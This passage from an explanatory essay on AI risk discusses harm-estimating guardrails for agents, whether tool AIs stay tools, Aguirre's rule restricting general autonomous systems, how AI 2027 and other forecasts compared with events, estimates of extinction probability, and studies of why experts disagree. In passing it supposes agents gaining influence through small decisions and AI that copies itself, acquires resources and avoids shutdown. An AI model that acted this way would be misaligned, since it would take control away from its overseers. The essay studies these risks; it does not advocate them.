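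They hope that such a system could help scientists, support safer research on superintelligence and act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. The limit would have to be extremely strict, because if agents took a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, they would cause one disaster a day on average. The accuracy of such small estimates is hard to check.

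Bengio and colleagues expect their system to become safer with more computing power, because more computing would bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. Their paper is a research plan, though, and doesn't show that a working system would match the abilities of today's leading models. Like narrow design tools, an honest system without goals could be dangerous, because it would give a terrorist an accurate answer unless its developers blocked the question.

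### Do tools stay tools?

Branwen's main objection to tool AI is that people want results more than advice. A driver uses Google Maps to get somewhere, and would often rather have the car do the driving. Human approval also takes up a growing share of the time as AI gets faster, so a competitor that removes the person can pull ahead.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, look something up, or run an experiment should learn more from the same effort. An agent can also always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

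This last argument depends on the agent having learned when not to act, and it doesn't account for damage outside the task. Also, many of Branwen's examples are actions inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine closely. A developer can allow these actions without giving the system a bank account or an internet connection. His economic argument is stronger, because the value in that case comes from acting in the world.

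Karnofsky responded to the claim that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals by saying that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore research on making agents safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. Such measures may work against a few reckless programmers, but they are less helpful if every large company builds agents openly. Drexler argues that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions. He may be right about a company's board, but agents can gain a lot of influence through smaller decisions that nobody considers strategic.

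Events since 2025 mostly support Branwen. The first version of ChatGPT was close to Karnofsky's tool. It could discuss many subjects but do nothing except reply, which showed that a system could be quite general without being an agent. Then, in early 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which could edit files and run programs. Claude Code asked for permission before many actions, but users could turn the requests off. By late 2026, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on such agents.

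Programming, however, suits agents unusually well because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. In work such as surgery, where mistakes are permanent and the law holds someone responsible, AI may be limited for much longer to giving advice that a person must approve.

### Building only narrow systems

Some campaigners conclude that governments should allow specialised AI and forbid the most general systems, at least for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton signed the statement.

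The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, has proposed a more detailed line. He would restrict systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and allow those with only one or two of these properties. Applied to some familiar examples, his rule looks like this:

| System | Highly capable | General | Acts independently | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
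| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Advanced chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Advanced agent for any office work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricted |

This rule is more precise than a ban on everything general, and it fits the argument that danger comes from the combination. But someone can turn the chatbot into the agent by writing a program that carries out its suggestions. To prevent this, a government would have to control who can run the model and what they connect it to. The rule also allows biological design tools, which would need separate controls.

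Regulators might prefer to limit the computing used for training, which is easier to measure than generality. Aguirre has suggested a cap of 10^27 operations. Evo 2, a large DNA model released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24, a five-hundredth of the cap, so the cap would not restrict specialised models like it. The cap would also weaken over time. If software efficiency doubled every year, after five years developers could build a system under the cap that would take 32 times as much computing today.

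The hardest problem is that a general model may be the best way to do narrow work. GPT-6 Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems, write software and learn unfamiliar games. A company that wanted only the mathematics might still train a general model and sell access to its mathematical abilities alone. The other abilities would remain in the weights, available to anyone inside the company or anyone who stole the weights. Drexler's translator has the same problem, since the broad knowledge that improves its translations could serve other purposes if someone retrained the model.

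Vermeer argues in Scientific American that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. Allowing only narrow systems partly avoids this objection because it would keep some of those benefits. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that specialised systems outperform general ones for the same resources, people would lose relatively little by giving up general systems. But if broad training is what makes AI good at difficult narrow tasks, they would lose much more, and every company and country would have a strong incentive to cheat.

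## What each side predicted and why experts still disagree

Giving up general AI makes sense only if the danger is real and fairly close. People on both sides have estimated how likely the danger is and when it would arrive, and some of those dates have passed. People who expect AI to replace humans have mostly forecast its abilities better than their critics have, but they have often been wrong about how soon those abilities would change jobs and companies.

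### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Williams recounts that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. The tournament's subject experts put the chance at 8.6%. AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

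The superforecasters gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance. An event with that chance should happen about once in 43 times, so a single miss could be bad luck. But if another forecaster had given it 50%, the medal would have been about 22 times as likely on her forecast as on theirs (50 / 2.3), and anyone who had trusted both equally should now favour her by 22 to one on this subject. By the same calculation, the result favours the experts over the superforecasters by less than four to one.

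Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, did much better with a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the scenario's main errors. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which hadn't appeared when the post came out in 2025. The blogger who praised the scenario helped write *AI 2027*, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but readers can check the dates themselves.

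Several forecasts of rapid change have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled by 15 August 2026, and only the one about the olympiad had come true. The four that failed were Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Hinton's about radiologists. The site picks the loudest predictions, so a success rate of one in five may not be typical of people who expect fast progress.

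Some of these verdicts depend on who is judging. *AI 2027* predicted that coding AIs would work more like employees in 2025, and its authors later called this fairly accurate. Altman made a similar forecast for the same year, but the ledger lists it as a miss. Neither forecast specified how many agents would have to do how much work for it to count as correct.

Altman has said his industry was roughly right about the technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026). Most of the failed forecasts above fit that description, though Musk's was about ability alone. This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adopt AI slowly, but not the sceptics who expected its abilities to stay narrow.

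Anthropic's ambitious forecast from March 2025 is still open. The company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", defined as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for scepticism. The Riemann proof supports the forecast in mathematics, but for the forecast to hold, Anthropic would need comparable results in biology, engineering and other fields within months.

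### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence about a year later. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it had forecast.

The scenario's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the scenario's published graph or its underlying model, which didn't match because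 the graph contained an error.

The scenario originally placed the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They abandoned that delay in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 includes progress that comes from larger computers, whereas the scenario's figure of 1.9 by the end of 2026 covers only software research. If software supplies two thirds of progress, as in Cotra's example, software research must already be about 2.05 times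 as fast.

The February grade still stands as a record of 2025, but its authors no longer use it to predict when later events will happen. Their reversal depends heavily on METR being right about one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found that its own models' progress had sped up only slightly, on a measure similar to METR's. And if Naam is right about everyday assignments, *AI 2027* still greatly overestimates how long a task agents can handle at work. The scenario could be ahead of events on one of these measures and far behind on another.

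The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have swung widely. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt more confident, but they moved the dates again three months later.

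People should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but this series shows that no single date deserves much confidence. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the boldest in the group, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that was nearly as bad an underestimate as the superforecasters' 2.3%.

Sceptics can also read too much into a slow year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that the very fast progress he had thought plausible hadn't happened. One sign of such progress would have been a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. METR's estimate passed eight hours with a model released the following February.

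### What experts expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

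People often quote the forecast year for AGI without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives before 2100. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The experts also answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic.

AI Impacts surveyed a larger group in late 2023, and 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences replied. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every occupation. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. It suggests that many researchers had no settled view and that their answers depended partly on the wording of the question.

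| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
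| Lifland and colleagues (2026) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues (2026) | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The last two forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their 2027 date for automated researchers. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the date.

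Different definitions can't explain the gap between the two ends of the table, since "all white-collar work" is close to the Institute's standard. One group thinks AI may well reach that level within about a year, while the median expert on the other panel expects it to take more than two decades. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is nearer the first group. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as expected instead of possible. He also asks why it took METR's report to convince them, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

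### Stated probabilities of extinction

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 10% (reported in Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% by 2100, and the tournament's AI experts gave 3%.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but their estimates are too sensitive to wording to distinguish a 5% risk from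 a 10% one.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, went further than Hubinger in November. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine describes this view as an outlier even among people who worry about AI, most of whom think such dangers are more likely years away than months.

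Franzen, a technology journalist, isn't persuaded. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. That assumes intelligence brings good values, which Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies, and Franzen gives no strong reason to reject the thesis. His better argument is that people could defend themselves with equally powerful AI systems on their side. The success of that defence would depend on whether developers can make such systems trustworthy and whether attack is easier than defence.

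Nobody can check these probabilities against a record of past extinctions, and short-term forecasting accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement either. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 2022 tournament three years later, it found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had been resolved by then and their views on existential risk. The superforecasters' mistake about the olympiad is a reason to distrust their predictions of when AI will gain particular abilities, but a much weaker reason to adopt Hubinger's estimate, which also depends on what AI would do with those abilities.

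### Why argument has changed few minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk simply because they haven't heard the other side's best arguments. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read and debate for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

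The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups' estimates closer together. Participants estimated the risk again for each event, once assuming it happened and once assuming it didn't. The most useful event was a finding by an independent group such as METR that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning whether this happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

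The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance of some extremely bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how fast AI would develop and whether people would have time to respond. Twenty-two people are too few to represent either camp, but the sceptics in this study did not think AI would always be harmless.

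Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar answer in a much larger comparison, *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to break down arguments about AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. They then set aside any conflict that would disappear if another were resolved, leaving what Koçak and colleagues call root divergences.

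| Kind of premise | Share of root divergences | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts, mostly about whether new jobs would replace the old ones as they have before.

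LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and good AI systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will keep modifying themselves and that people will get no second chance after a failure.

Podcast guests may not be typical experts, and the reasons they give for their beliefs may not be their real ones. The models' sorting is also debatable. They classed as factual the question of whether past countermeasures against new technologies are a guide to dangers that allow no recovery. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every detail of that history and still disagree on this question, because it concerns what counts as evidence.

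Benchmark results can also leave the disagreement unresolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores for 2025. But someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off if they doubt that the scores measure progress towards it. A new record on FrontierMath would then confirm their forecast without changing their view of AI's future.

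Experts also disagree because they start from different beliefs about how likely superintelligence is. Williams notes that sceptics begin from the reasonable principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Suppose one person gives superintelligence this decade a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if it is coming. The first should move to about 9% and the second to about 91%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 49 to about 82 percentage points. More evidence of the same strength would bring them together, but only if they kept agreeing on how strong it was.

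### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who build AI. Critics suspect a commercial motive, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that attracts investors. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, argued in an essay for the news site Zeteo in September 2026 that people shouldn't assume they can trust the industry's account of where AI is heading.

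A commercial motive could explain both the AI companies' earlier warnings about jobs and their later reassurances, in which case it gives no reason to believe one more than the other. Reason offers hype as one possible explanation for the warnings, and notes that the companies' chief executives have since become more optimistic. The economist David Autor suggests that they may have realised it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy.

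Williams replies that many people who take superintelligence seriously don't work for the companies. Some have left them, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September before accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Kokotajlo, who broke with OpenAI in 2024. Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company based on world models, so he stands to gain if language models reach their limits.

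A source's interests matter when other people have to take its word for something. The most important current case is Anthropic's evidence about how fast its research is moving, because the public version leaves out so much. Interests don't affect whether an argument is sound. Who paid for Carlsmith's report doesn't change how likely his premises are, and Anthropic's interest in the Riemann proof doesn't matter to someone who can run the Lean check.

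METR saw that evidence and takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on their permission to do this work. Mother Jones reports that a co-author of METR's report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and now requires researchers in that position to withdraw. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. These ties are a good reason to want someone without them to see the same data, though they don't show that METR's estimate is wrong.
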